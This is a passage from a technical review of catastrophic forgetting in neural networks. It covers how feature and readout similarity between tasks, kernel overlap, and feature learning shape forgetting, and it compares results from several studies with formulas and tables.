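When β = 0.5, the rules have length 1, there is no noise, and C and D have identical rules, the coefficient is −0.0625. Average forgetting over the first three tasks is then 0.65 if A and B have the same rule, 0.60 if their rules are perpendicular, and 0.56 if they are opposite.

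The coefficient combines three effects. The distance between A and B adds 0.125 times its square to the final error on task A and 0.0625 times its square to the final error on task B. It also adds 0.25 times its square to the error on task B immediately after the model trains on B, because that training starts from weights suited to a different rule. Forgetting is the final error minus this earlier error, so the third effect is subtracted and the coefficient is negative.

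Going from identical to opposite rules reduces average forgetting by 0.08 but raises the average final error over the four tasks by 0.19, so the lower forgetting is not a sign of better memory. Lin and colleagues proved that the final error always rises with the distance between any two rules.

They also tested both predictions in 2023 with a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST. In each task, the network had to decide whether a digit belonged to a set of five, and tasks counted as more similar when their sets shared more digits. With two tasks, forgetting fell steadily as the number of shared digits grew from zero to five. When the sets shared no digits, task B reversed the correct answer for every image. With four tasks, forgetting rose as the first two sets shared more digits, in all three arrangements tested. These networks trained on only 200 images per task, and the results are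 averages over three runs. The two-task result agrees with the 2026 experiment in *Formalizing Forgetting*, in which a final task with more unfamiliar classes caused more forgetting.

The same coefficients affect which task order is best. Lin and colleagues proved that strictly alternating between two kinds of task minimises forgetting when there are equal numbers of each and four or six tasks in total. The bounds in *Formalizing Forgetting*, which cover a single pass through the data, support separating similar tasks only if the loss is strongly convex (its curvature never falls below a positive minimum) and each task has enough data. Otherwise, they support placing similar tasks together.

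### Assumptions behind the results

All the exact results above assume a linear model, squared loss and training to convergence on each task. Only some also assume that one rule can fit every task.

Linearity keeps the angles between tasks fixed, which holds approximately for a network in the lazy regime but not when training changes the features.

With squared loss, each task's solutions form a flat set, and training projects onto that set. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) uses the same projection framework for classification with very weak regularization, provided that a single linear classifier separates the classes in every task. In that setting, the solution sets have flat faces and edges, so a projection may end on a face or a corner, and the 45-degree result does not automatically carry over.

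Convergence matters because a projection is complete only when the model fits the new task exactly. *Formalizing Forgetting* does not assume an exact fit and allows other convex losses, such as regularized logistic regression, but it derives only upper bounds. These bounds never decrease as the distance between tasks grows, so, as the paper acknowledges, they cannot reproduce a peak at intermediate similarity or the negative coefficient of Lin and colleagues.

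Only Evron and colleagues assume that a single rule fits both tasks. Goldfarb and colleagues assume only that some rule fits task A, which guarantees that a rotated version of it fits task B. A single rule will almost certainly fit both if p is at least 2d, but usually won't if p is smaller. Lin and colleagues allow the rules to conflict and the labels to be noisy, but they assume Gaussian inputs.

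The 45-degree result also depends on the limit that Evron and colleagues place on the length of the shared rule. In the earlier example with opposite labels, a single rule fits both tasks until their features coincide, but that rule gets longer as the features become more similar, and the drift keeps rising instead of peaking at 45 degrees.

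## How do similar inputs and similar answers differ in their effects?

Suppose a network learns to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and then learns to tell digits above 4 from the rest. Lee and colleagues use this pair of MNIST tasks to separate similarity in features from similarity in readouts. The tasks can use the same features, since features that identify each digit are enough for both. But they require different readouts, because the network has to group the digits differently. In contrast, a network that learns to count blue squares and then red circles must detect different things, but it can convert what it detects into a count in the same way.

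If the network has a single output, kernel overlap is the same for a new digit task (task B) as for a repeat of the old one (task A), because the images are the same, but the effects on task A are very different. Suppose the correct output is +1 for odd digits and −1 for even ones in task A, and +1 for digits above 4 and −1 for the others in task B. The two rules disagree on 1, 3, 6 and 8. If the network fits task A and then task B exactly on the same images, and every digit is equally common, it ends up wrong about task A on 40% of them. Its mean squared error on task A rises from 0 to 1.6, whereas repeating task A would have left it at 0.

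### A model with separate controls

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived formulas for both kinds of similarity in a linear model. A short list s of random numbers determines both the input and the target. For task A,

x = G_A s and y = Q_A s,

where G_A and Q_A are random matrices that the network never sees. In the digit example, s would describe which digit the image shows, G_A how that digit appears in the pixels, and Q_A what the correct answer is. Task B has its own matrices, G_B and Q_B. Each entry of G_B copies the matching entry of G_A with probability ρ_F and is otherwise a new random number, so ρ_F measures feature similarity. Readout similarity, ρ_R, is the same probability for Q_B and Q_A.

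A linear network with one set of weights learns task A and then task B, each to convergence. The input has many more dimensions than s. If the error of an untrained network is 1, the average results are

transfer = ρ_F (2ρ_R − ρ_F),

retention = 1 − ρ_F² (1 − 2ρ_F ρ_R + ρ_F²).

Transfer is how much learning task A lowers the error on task B before any training on B. Retention is how far the error on task A, after training on both tasks, remains below that of the untrained network. A retention of 1 means perfect memory, and a negative value means that the network does worse on task A than it did before any training.

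The network fits task A exactly, so forgetting is 1 minus retention:

forgetting = ρ_F² (1 − 2ρ_F ρ_R + ρ_F²).

The bracketed expression is the mean squared residual, which equals 1 minus transfer. The factor ρ_F² comes from the overlap, because with so many input dimensions, every principal angle between the two tasks has a cosine of about ρ_F. A squared correction of 1 to task B's outputs therefore causes a squared drift of ρ_F² on task A. This is the earlier one-vector example, averaged over random labels with correlation ρ_R.

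| Readout similarity | ρ_F = 0 | ρ_F = 0.25 | ρ_F = 0.5 | ρ_F = 0.75 | ρ_F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ_R = 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 2 |
| ρ_R = 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1 |
| ρ_R = 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |

### Why familiar inputs with new answers are the worst case

Forgetting is greatest when the features are identical and the readouts are unrelated. The network then initially responds to task B's inputs exactly as it would to task A's. Those answers are unrelated to the correct ones, so the error on task B starts at 2. An output of zero would have an error of 1, so transfer is −1. Training on task B has to change the same weights that task A depends on. Afterwards the network gives task B's answers to task A's inputs, and its error on task A is 2.

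When task B has new inputs but familiar answers, forgetting and transfer are both zero. The weights that task A uses hardly respond to task B's inputs, so the network starts task B with outputs near zero and learns it along other directions. The similarity between the answers doesn't help, because a linear model can reuse what it learned only through shared features. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2021) also concludes that a network can avoid forgetting when the tasks' inputs are dissimilar and their input-output rules are similar.

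Greater readout similarity always reduces forgetting in Hiratani's model, but the size of the reduction depends on how similar the features are. Going from unrelated to identical readouts lowers forgetting by 2ρ_F³, where ρ_F is the feature similarity. This reduction is 2 when the features are identical and only 0.03 when ρ_F is 0.25.

The effect of feature similarity (ρ_F) on transfer also depends on readout similarity (ρ_R). For a given ρ_R, transfer is greatest when ρ_F equals ρ_R, and it becomes negative once ρ_F exceeds twice ρ_R. Beyond that point, the network would start task B with a lower error if it had never learned task A.

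### A test on permuted digits

Hiratani (2024) also tested these predictions on an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 1,500 neurons, using MNIST images as inputs. To make the answers adjustable, Hiratani wrote each digit as a four-bit binary number and used a random matrix to turn the bits into ten target values. Redrawing some of the matrix's entries changed the readout, and shuffling some of the pixels changed the features.

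The network trained on task A for 100 epochs and on task B for 10. When the images stayed the same and the answers changed completely, transfer and retention fell below zero. When the pixels changed completely and the answers stayed the same, retention was high and transfer was about zero. This strong asymmetry remained after 100 epochs on task B.

The standard permuted MNIST benchmark keeps the labels the same, so it tests only the mild combination. A method that does well on it may still fail when familiar inputs need new answers.

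### Shared inputs in the kernel regime

The lazy-regime analysis by Karakida and Akaho covers both repeated tasks and tasks that share an input distribution but have different target functions. The similarity ρ of the target functions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

The error on task A after training on task B falls linearly as ρ rises. With many noise-free examples of both tasks, it approaches 2(1 − ρ) times the error of a model that always predicts zero. Hiratani's formula gives the same result when ρ_F is 1. The same calculation applies to the digit tasks, whose labels have a correlation of 0.2, and gives 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6. In 2021, Karakida and Akaho found that the theory closely matched simulations of networks with 4,000 neurons per layer.

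They emphasise that forgetting occurs "even with very similar targets". With enough data, the error on task A is close to zero before task B begins, so almost any difference between the targets raises that error by a large factor. The absolute increase can still be small. If ρ is 0.99, the final error is only 2% of the error from always predicting zero.

Learning task A first can help with task B, even when learning task B then causes forgetting of task A. If task A has many more examples than task B, learning it first lowers the final error on task B whenever ρ is above 0.5. When ρ is between 0.5 and 1, learning task B still raises the error on task A.

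### Where the kernel-overlap claim fits

The table shows forgetting at the four extremes of Hiratani's model. Task A is always to tell odd digits from even ones in ordinary images, and each cell gives a version of task B that roughly matches that extreme.

| | Same readout | Unrelated readout |
|---|---|---|
| Same features | 0 (odd against even again) | 2 (small against large) |
| Unrelated features | 0 (odd against even, shuffled pixels) | 0 (small against large, shuffled pixels) |

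With a single output, kernel overlap differs between rows but not between columns. Doan and colleagues' claim that forgetting grows with overlap fits the right-hand column, where forgetting rises from 0 to 2 as the features become more alike. In the left-hand column, where the labels stay the same, forgetting is 0 at both ends and peaks at 0.06 when ρ_F is 0.5. Goldfarb and colleagues found the same curve for heavily overparameterized models, also with the labels unchanged.

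The right-hand column is more typical of this model. According to the formula, forgetting rises with feature similarity over the whole range unless ρ_R is above about 0.94, and it is greatest at an intermediate feature similarity only if ρ_R is above about 0.96. So for a fixed readout similarity, the claim fails only when the two tasks need almost identical readouts.

In practice, however, the two similarities may rise together. If ρ_F and ρ_R both equal ρ, forgetting is

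ρ² (1 − ρ²),

which peaks at 0.25 when ρ is about 0.71, or an angle of 45 degrees. Evron and colleagues found the same worst angle for tasks that share a single linear rule. The curves match because, when one random rule labels two inputs, the correlation between the labels equals the cosine of the angle between the inputs.

Much of the disagreement about similarity therefore arises because researchers hold different things fixed. Forgetting rises with similarity if the features become more alike while the readouts remain different. It falls if the features are identical and only the readouts become more alike, as in Karakida and Akaho's analysis. If both change together, forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity.

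### Overlap that the answers do not use

Even when the readouts differ, some of the overlap between two tasks may be irrelevant. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, studied wide networks with a shared readout. In a simplified version of their theory that keeps the hidden weights fixed, the error on task A's training data after training on task B is

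2(γ_RF − γ_rule).

The relevant-feature similarity, γ_RF, measures how much of the weights that solve each task lies in the directions the two tasks share. The rule similarity, γ_rule, measures how well the two solutions agree along those directions. Forgetting is low if both quantities are small, or if both are large and nearly equal.

They also defined a third quantity, which equals the mean squared cosine of the principal angles when both tasks have the same number of examples. To vary the three quantities separately, they built tasks from CIFAR-100 images. In each task, some images had a target of +1 or −1, and the rest were distractors with a target of 0. They varied how many images the tasks shared, how many of the shared images were distractors, and how many labels changed sign. Forgetting of the first task after learning the second depended on the difference between γ_RF and γ_rule,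 but not on the mean squared cosine.

For example, suppose each task has 10 targets and 10 distractors, and the features of different images are perpendicular. If the tasks share only their distractors, the mean squared cosine is 0.5, but nothing is forgotten because the answer to each shared image is 0 in both tasks. If they instead share only their targets and half of the labels change sign, the mean squared cosine is again 0.5, but the error on task A rises to 2.

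### When each task has its own readout

All the results so far assume that both tasks use the same outputs. If each task has its own outputs, similar features with different readouts need not cause a conflict, because the network can learn a new readout without changing the old one.

In the lazy regime, separate readouts can eliminate forgetting. Karakida and Akaho point out that the outputs of an infinitely wide network do not affect each other during training. The kernel between two outputs is a sum over hidden neurons, and each term contains the product of the neuron's readout weights for those outputs. These weights are random and independent, so the positive and negative terms cancel. Forgetting with separate readouts therefore requires a network of finite width or one whose features change during training.

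Lee and colleagues studied the second possibility in 2021. In their setup, two "teacher" networks, each with two layers and fixed weights, label random inputs. A "student" network trains on teacher A's labels and then on teacher B's. The two tasks share the student's hidden weights, but each has its own readout. Every training step uses a new input, so training and test error are the same. Forgetting is the rise in the student's error on teacher A's labels since the switch to teacher B.

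In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden neuron and the student has two, which is enough to learn both tasks. Feature similarity is the cosine of the angle between the teachers' hidden weight vectors, and the researchers set it by choosing that angle.

- With identical features, the error on task A rose quickly after the switch, but the student then partly recovered and its error levelled off at a fairly low value.
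- With perpendicular features, the error stayed flat for a while before rising.
- With intermediate similarity, forgetting was greatest. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can devote one neuron to each teacher when their features are perpendicular, but has more trouble separating features that are correlated.

To vary the readouts as well, they used teachers with many hidden neurons and measured readout similarity by the inner product of the teachers' readout weights. The pattern depended on when they measured forgetting. Immediately after the switch, forgetting was faster when the readouts were more similar. Peak forgetting during training was lowest for perpendicular features with identical readouts, and highest for nearly identical tasks. By the end of training, forgetting was lowest when both features and readouts were identical, and highest at moderate similarity. When either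 kind of similarity was fixed, forgetting was usually greatest at an intermediate value of the other.

For a given total of feature and readout similarity, Lee and colleagues found the most forgetting when the two were about equal. Hiratani's formula differs. With a total of 1, it gives forgetting of 2 if the features are identical and the readouts unrelated, but only 0.19 if both similarities are 0.5. The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues' networks have a separate readout for each task. In the digit example, a network with a new output for small and large digits can keep its old output for odd and even ones. Shan and colleagues also found that forgetting is relatively mild with separate readouts. However, when the tasks are dissimilar enough, the network in their theory remembers the old task perfectly but fails to generalise on the new one.

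Even when the student has a separate readout for each task, the similarity of the teachers' readouts still matters because a teacher's readout influences which features the student learns. If teacher A gives one of its hidden neurons a readout weight of zero, that neuron has no effect on the labels, so the student does not learn its feature. If teacher B uses that feature, the student has to learn it later, which changes the shared hidden weights. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the student's hidden weights moved more when two teachers with identical features had less similar readouts.

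### How long the intermediate peak lasts

Several experiments suggest that the peak in forgetting at intermediate feature similarity can be temporary. The simplest version of Lee and colleagues' model used neurons with a smooth, S-shaped activation function. With ReLU neurons, which are more common in practice and output zero for any negative input, forgetting again peaked at intermediate similarity soon after the switch to task B. But by the end of training on task B, more similar features meant less forgetting.

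Hiratani's permuted-digit network also used ReLU neurons. When the readouts were nearly identical, forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity after 10 epochs on task B but not after 100. In Goldfarb and colleagues' 2024 experiment on permuted digits, forgetting still peaked there after 100 epochs per task. Their networks were narrower and learned ordinary digit labels, but it isn't clear whether either difference explains the result. Measuring forgetting only once, especially early in training on task B, can therefore give the wrong idea of how it depends on similarity.

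### What a new readout can recover

In a January 2026 experiment, *Putting a Face to Forgetting* varied features and their roles separately, using a small linear model. The model's encoder represents 80 known features in 20 dimensions, which forces many of them to share directions. The model learns five tasks in a row, each with its own readouts.

Feature overlap measures how much the same features are active in different tasks. Contribution alignment measures whether a shared feature predicts the answer in the same way in both tasks. It is 0 if the feature points to opposite answers in the two tasks, about 0.5 if the feature is uninformative in the new task, and 1 if its role is the same. Forgetting is the fraction of the original accuracy that the model loses, averaged over the earlier tasks.

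Forgetting was close to zero without feature overlap. With full overlap, it was 0.33 when the roles were opposite, 0.36 when the features were uninformative and 0.21 when the roles were the same. Opposite roles were not clearly the worst, though the difference between 0.33 and 0.36 is small. By contrast, with a shared output and identical features, Hiratani's formula gives 4 for opposite answers and 2 for unrelated ones. With separate readouts, the new readout can reverse the sign of a feature that points the other way, so the feature remains useful. If a feature is uninformative, training on the new task does not push the encoder to preserve it.

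The loss of 0.21 at full overlap and full alignment is consistent with the earlier result that repeating a task causes no forgetting, because that result assumed that the network already gives the right answers on task B. A network with a new, untrained readout does not, so it starts with a large residual even if the task is the same, and training changes the encoder as well as the readout.

The researchers also trained a new linear readout, or probe, on the encoder after training to measure how much accuracy it could recover. At full overlap and full alignment, the probe showed almost no loss. The encoder therefore still held the information needed for the old tasks, but the original readouts no longer decoded it correctly. The feature vectors had grown by about 44% on average because the later tasks reinforced them. A readout fitted to a vector of length 1 gives an output 44% too large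 when the length is 1.44, even if the direction is unchanged.

This kind of forgetting is relatively easy to repair, because retraining only the readout on some of task A's data would restore most of the accuracy. Squared drift does not separate such a change of scale from a loss of information, since both change the network's outputs.

A fresh readout recovered less when the tasks conflicted. At full overlap with opposite roles, the loss was still 0.16, about half of the 0.33 measured with the original readouts. The features had not faded in this case either, as their vectors had also grown by about 44%. The paper attributes the remaining loss to how the encoderfits 80 features into 20 dimensions, arranging them to interfere as little as possible with the current task. Training on a conflicting task changes this arrangement, which makes some of the old features hard for any linear readout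 to separate.

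## How well does kernel overlap predict forgetting in trained networks?

In 2021, Doan and colleagues tested their claim on Rotated MNIST, their 15-task benchmark of rotated digits. They plotted the drop in accuracy on the first task after training on the fifteenth against the largest value of the overlap matrix. Forgetting was greater when this value was higher.

However, every point in the plot uses the same tasks, with the fifteenth always rotated 70 degrees from the first. The differences in overlap must therefore come from something else, such as the training method or the number of gradients it stores to project overlap out of each update. The plot supports the mechanism, since the network forgot less when training left less overlap between the same tasks. It doesn't test whether a network forgets more when the second task is more like the first.

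Testing that would require training every network the same way and varying the rotation angle. A smaller angle would raise the overlap but also shrink the residual, because a network that recognises upright digits already recognises most digits rotated by 5 degrees.

The accuracy drop is also hard to attribute to one overlap matrix, because each matrix describes a single pair of tasks. The drop on the first task, measured after the fifteenth, includes drift from all 14 tasks learned since.

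### Forecasting the drift

Hidekel and Raviv tested the whole drift formula in 2026. Before training on task B, they used the kernels and the residual to forecast the drift. The cosine similarity between the forecast and the actual drift was above 0.99 for both a small fully connected network on Split MNIST and a convolutional network with about 200,000 weights on Split CIFAR-10.

A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, so the part of the drift that the forecast misses can be 14% as long as the drift. The cosine also compares only direction, so it doesn't measure how well the formula predicts the amount of drift. A forecast with half the correct length would get the same score. On Split MNIST, a single output pattern carried 78% of the squared drift, so a forecast that got only this pattern right would have a cosine of 0.88.

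The match was even closer when Hidekel and Raviv trained only a linear readout on the frozen features of large pretrained image networks. On Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the cosine was less than a millionth below 1 for DINOv2, about six millionths below 1 for ViT-B/16, and 0.006 below 1 for ResNet-18.

This second result is an algebraic identity, because the linearisation is exact when only the readout trains. Training and the formula then solve the same least-squares problem, so they must agree if training converges. Hidekel and Raviv attribute the larger gap for ResNet-18 to incomplete convergence.

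The match on small networks is better evidence about ordinary training, provided that the hidden layers were trained too. Hidekel and Raviv leave this unclear, because the sentence that describes these networks as "trained from scratch" also refers to a frozen backbone (fixed hidden layers). If the hidden layers were fixed, this match would also be an identity.

### Forecasting the amount from the kernel norm

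Hidekel and Raviv predicted the amount of forgetting from a simpler quantity, the Frobenius norm of the cross-task kernel K_AB. Its rank correlation with the size of forgetting was 0.88 on Split MNIST and 0.36 (p = 0.053) on Split CIFAR-10. They define forgetting as drift in the network's outputs, so these correlations do not necessarily hold for lost accuracy.

The Split MNIST figure is based on 30 measurements, but these come from only ten pairs of tasks, with three training runs for each. Runs of the same pair are not independent evidence about how task pairs differ. If ten independent pairs gave the same correlations, the p-value would be about 0.001 for Split MNIST and 0.3 for Split CIFAR-10. The ten pairs are not fully independent either, because they are combinations of the same five tasks.

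The norm also depends on the scale of the features, so a strong correlation could appear even if every pair of tasks had the same principal angles. A direct test of Doan and colleagues' claim would correlate forgetting with the angles.

Split MNIST may also be an unusually favourable case for any measure that leaves out the residual. With a shared output layer, each new task requires high outputs for two digits that the network has not been trained to classify. The residual is therefore probably about the same size for every pair of tasks, and in that case drift should grow with overlap.

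Hidekel and Raviv attribute the weaker correlation on Split CIFAR-10 to larger departures from the lazy regime in convolutional networks. But their full forecast had a cosine above 0.99 on the same benchmark. If the linear approximation was accurate enough to achieve that, the norm may have predicted forgetting less well because it ignores the residual and task B's own kernel. Their results can't settle which explanation is right, because the cosine measures only the forecast's direction, not its length.

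### The same kernels with a random residual

As noted earlier, the drift on Split MNIST spread over many more of task A's output patterns when Hidekel and Raviv replaced the real residual with a random one. They also measured this spread with the participation ratio

(Σᵢ eᵢ)² / Σᵢ eᵢ²,

where eᵢ is the squared drift in pattern i. If the drift is spread equally over ten patterns, the ratio is 10. If 78% of it is in one pattern and 22% in another, the ratio is about 1.5.

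| Quantity | Effective number of patterns | Share of the largest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Actual drift on task A | 1.6 | 78% |
| Drift from a random residual | 123 | 1% |
| Eigenvalues of task A's kernel | 16.5 | 15% |
| Change in task B's outputs | 2.2 | 65% |

A few weight directions affect task A's outputs much more than the rest, but the third row shows that this alone doesn't explain why the drift concentrated in the matching patterns. The actual drift was about ten times more concentrated than the eigenvalues, and the drift from a random residual was far less concentrated.

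The inverse kernel in the formula probably explains why the random residual had such a diffuse effect. A random vector contains similar amounts of all of task B's output patterns, and the inverse kernel amplifies the many weak ones.

The bottom row shows why the real residual behaves differently. If the network fits task B exactly, its outputs on task B change by exactly the residual. A ratio of 2.2 therefore means the real residual consisted mainly of about two of task B's patterns. This is plausible because every image in a new task needs much the same correction, with higher outputs for the new digits and lower ones for the old. Hidekel and Raviv instead attribute the concentration in task B to the rapid decay of the kernel's eigenvalues, but a network with the same eigenvalues that fitted a random residual exactly would change its outputs in many patterns.

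The overlap matrix was the same with either residual, so overlap alone cannot determine which of task A's outputs will change, or in what combination. The comparison provides less evidence about the total amount of forgetting, because the participation ratio measures only how the drift is spread out.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* provides more direct evidence about the amount of forgetting. When the tasks' features overlapped fully, forgetting depended on whether the tasks used those features in the same way. Even when they did, the model lost some accuracy although the features were almost unchanged as measured by CKA, so comparing features alone would not have revealed the loss.

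### Few vulnerable patterns

Hidekel and Raviv describe forgetting as low-rank, meaning that most of the drift lies in a few output patterns. On Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, between one and six patterns accounted for 50–90% of the drift. They call the strongest patterns of task A's kernel the "vulnerable subspace" because training on another task can most easily move the outputs along them.

For a linear readout on frozen features, they also derive a rule for how many patterns are vulnerable. Let the network have C outputs, and let G be the matrix of inner products between the feature vectors of task A's inputs. With squared loss, the outputs do not share any trainable weights, so the kernel is

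K_AA = I_C ⊗ G.

K_AA contains one copy of G for each of the C outputs and zeros between different outputs, so each eigenvalue of G appears C times in K_AA. If G has k_G strong patterns, K_AA has about C · k_G.

In the tested networks, the effective number of patterns in G was between 2.1 and 3.1. This gives 20 to 30 vulnerable patterns with ten outputs and more than 200 with 100 outputs. The drift from one new task involved far fewer. The rule counts the patterns in which some later task could easily cause drift, and the residual determines which of them a particular task disturbs.

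In a two-task experiment on Split MNIST, the ten strongest patterns of task A's kernel contained 97% of the squared drift. After all five tasks, a larger share of the drift lay outside these patterns.

### Penalising drift in these patterns

If most harmful drift lies in a few patterns, a network should forget less when training prevents drift in those patterns alone. Hidekel and Raviv tested this with a penalty that they call spectral regularization. After each task, they store some of its inputs and the network's outputs on them, and compute the k strongest patterns of the task's kernel. For two tasks, they then add

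(μ/k) Σⱼ (uⱼᵀ δ_A)²

to the loss on task B. Here uⱼ is the j-th of the k patterns and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Outputs can change freely in all other patterns.

The table compares this penalty with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which restricts changes to important weights, and learning without forgetting (LwF), which penalises changes in all the outputs on stored inputs. Each cell shows the final accuracy over all tasks, in percent, followed in brackets by the average fall in accuracy since each task was learned, in percentage points.

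| Method | Split MNIST, shared outputs | Split CIFAR-10, shared outputs | Split MNIST, separate outputs | Split CIFAR-10, separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.7 (99.6) | 17.5 (85.8) | 92.2 (9.4) | 79.2 (16.7) |
| EWC | 19.8 (99.5) | 18.7 (88.7) | 98.4 (1.7) | 88.4 (1.2) |
| LwF | 80.3 (23.9) | 29.0 (77.4) | 99.3 (0.5) | 89.2 (4.6) |
| Spectral penalty | 77.9 (11.3) | 32.0 (51.6) | 99.4 (0.4) | 86.3 (7.0) |

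With shared outputs, the spectral penalty reduced forgetting the most on both benchmarks, partly because the network learned the tasks less well to begin with. On Split MNIST, average accuracy immediately after learning each task works out to about 87% with the penalty, compared with 99% with LwF or no protection. LwF therefore ended with a higher final accuracy despite forgetting twice as much.

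On Split MNIST, the penalty cut drift in the ten vulnerable patterns it targeted by a factor of about 150 and left drift elsewhere almost unchanged. A network that learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9 still classified 93.5% of the old digits correctly with the penalty, but none without protection. These results are good evidence that drift in the vulnerable patterns causes most of the forgetting on that benchmark. Targeting worked less well on Split CIFAR-10, where drift in the vulnerable patterns fell by a factor of about five.

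With separate outputs for each task, the spectral penalty lost its advantage. Several methods nearly eliminated forgetting on Split MNIST, and both EWC and LwF beat the spectral penalty on Split CIFAR-10. Hidekel and Raviv note that their counting rule does not predict an advantage here, because the repeated eigenvalues come from the outputs that tasks share.

Protecting only the strongest pattern was far from enough on Split MNIST. In a separate test with shared outputs, final accuracy was 43% with one protected pattern, 80% with ten and 85% with 50. The pattern that accounts for most of the drift from one new task is not necessarily the strongest in the old task's kernel, and later tasks may disturb other patterns. Small drifts can also change the predicted class if two outputs are close.

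The benefit of selecting patterns also depends on how much old data the method stores. On Split MNIST with 20 stored inputs, the spectral penalty reached 71.8% accuracy and LwF reached 67.1%. With 200 stored inputs, LwF did better, reaching 92.4% compared with 88.3% for the spectral penalty. On Split CIFAR-100 with frozen features and a shared readout, the two methods were nearly equal at about 40%.

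### Why protecting individual weights can fail

EWC failed with shared outputs even though it chose the right weights. On Split MNIST, Hidekel and Raviv found a rank correlation of 0.996 between the importance EWC gave each weight and that weight's contribution to the vulnerable patterns. Yet when the network learned a second task, EWC roughly halved the drift both inside and outside those patterns.

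For example, in a network with two weights and the output w₁ + w₂, raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 1 increases it by 2. EWC penalises the squared change in each weight separately, so both movements get the same penalty, and EWC can't restrict the one that changes the output without also restricting the one that doesn't.

Hidekel and Raviv argue that the vulnerable directions "live in output space, not parameter space". This is misleading in the lazy regime, because the drift in each output pattern is proportional to the movement along its matching direction in weight space, so penalising one is the same as penalising the other. This explains why penalties on individual weights can fail, but not why all methods that work on the weights should. Gradient projection memory, which blocks whole directions in weight space, reached only about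 10% accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 with frozen features. It may have protected the wrong directions or left too little freedom to learn new tasks.

### Changes in the vulnerable patterns

The spectral penalty uses patterns computed at the end of each task, so it becomes less accurate if they later change. Hidekel and Raviv recomputed the first task's patterns as the network learned further tasks, and measured the principal angles between the original and recomputed sets. After four more tasks on Split MNIST, the average angle was 25.9 degrees and the largest was 83 degrees. On Split CIFAR-10, the average was 34 degrees, which may explain why the penalty targeted the drift less effectively there.

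If the features had been frozen and only a linear readout trained, the kernel would not have changed and the angles would have stayed at zero. The rotation therefore shows that the hidden layers changed during these runs. A forecast of forgetting made at the end of task A can be accurate for the next task but unreliable several tasks later.

Hidekel and Raviv acknowledge this limit and make no predictions for long sequences. They also expect the formula to become less accurate when all layers of a deep network are trained. The formula assumes squared loss, whereas language models normally use cross-entropy, which couples the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about ordinary language-model training.

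### Overlap in larger networks

More recent work finds similar interference in larger networks without using the full tangent kernel. In November 2026, Kallel and colleagues took the weight matrix of each hidden layer in their robot-control network, image classifier and GPT-2, and compared its singular values with the range expected for a random matrix. A small share of these values had moved above the range during training, and the researchers call the corresponding directions the upper edge.

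They then passed the next task's data through the network before training on it. A weight matrix's gradient is built from the layer's inputs and the error signals sent back to it, so they measured how strongly each lay along the upper edge. In each of the three networks, both were stronger along these directions than along ordinary ones in at least 90% of the hidden matrices. In three example layers, the second task's inputs were 6.3 to 7.3 times stronger along the upper edge than along an average ordinary direction. The difference was smaller for the error signals, which depend on the new task's targets.

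Training then changed the weights most along the same directions. In one layer of the image classifier, the parts of the matrix that involve the upper edge made up 11% of the entries but accounted for 39% of the squared weight change. To test whether such changes cause forgetting, the researchers undid the part of each later task's weight change that involved directions with unusually large or small singular values. This reduced the loss on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. Undoing changes that involved the same number of ordinary directions helped much less.

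These experiments support the idea that new tasks reuse the directions that old tasks depend on, and that this reuse causes forgetting in ordinary deep networks. But Kallel and colleagues did not compare more similar tasks with less similar ones. Their results suggest that substantial overlap is common even between tasks as different as English text and mathematics. If so, finding overlap may do little to predict which pairs of tasks will interfere most.

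Loss gradients, which include the model's errors, can help identify which answers a language model will forget. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the loss gradient of each old question with that of the new training data. Among the questions whose gradients opposed the new data's, it compared the most strongly opposed third with the most weakly opposed third. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fine-tuning caused Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small language model, to forget 137 questions in the strongly opposed group and 4 in the weakly opposed group. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, it forgot 113 and 37.

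The gradient for every question in this comparison pointed against the gradient for the new data, so the experiment does not isolate overlap. Weak opposition could mean that the old and new examples shared few tangent features, or that they shared many but their errors did not conflict much.

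## What changes when training alters the network's features?

The forecast of drift in the lazy regime uses one set of tangent features, computed before training on task B begins. In an ordinary network the features change as the weights move, and the cross-task kernel changes with them. For very small steps, Graldi and colleagues show that task A's outputs change at a rate of K_AB(t) times the errors that remain on task B at time t. The total drift is therefore

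δ_A = ∫ K_AB(t) r_B(t) dt,

where r_B(t) starts at the residual and shrinks as the network learns. This equation holds for any amount of feature learning. But it needs the kernel at every moment of training on task B, and no measurement of overlap made beforehand can supply that.

A network with three weights shows what can go wrong. Its output is f(x) = v (u·x), where u holds two weights and v is the readout, so its kernel is

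k(x, x′) = v² (x·x′) + (u·x)(u·x′).

Let u start at (0, 0) and v at 1. Task A has the input (1, 0) with a target of 1, and task B has the input (0.6, 0.8). Training on task A raises the cosine between the two tasks' tangent features from 0.60 to 0.66. The tasks become more similar by this measure even though their inputs stay the same.

Task B now has the input (0, 1) and a target of 1. The two tasks' tangent features are perpendicular both at the start and after training on task A, so the overlap bound on drift is zero. But training on task B raises the shared readout v from 1.27 to 1.45, which raises task A's output from 1 to 1.14. If v starts at 10 instead, the weights hardly move and task A's output drifts by only about 0.00005.

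### How far the kernel moved in the 2021 experiments

In 2021, Doan and colleagues tested their assumption that the kernel stays constant by measuring, after each task, how far it had moved from its initial value. On the MNIST benchmarks, the change grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. On Split CIFAR, which divides the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks, the kernel changed during the first task and then stayed at about the same distance from its initial value. They took this as support for the assumption on Split CIFAR and suggested that the small amount of data, 2,500 images per task, helped it hold.

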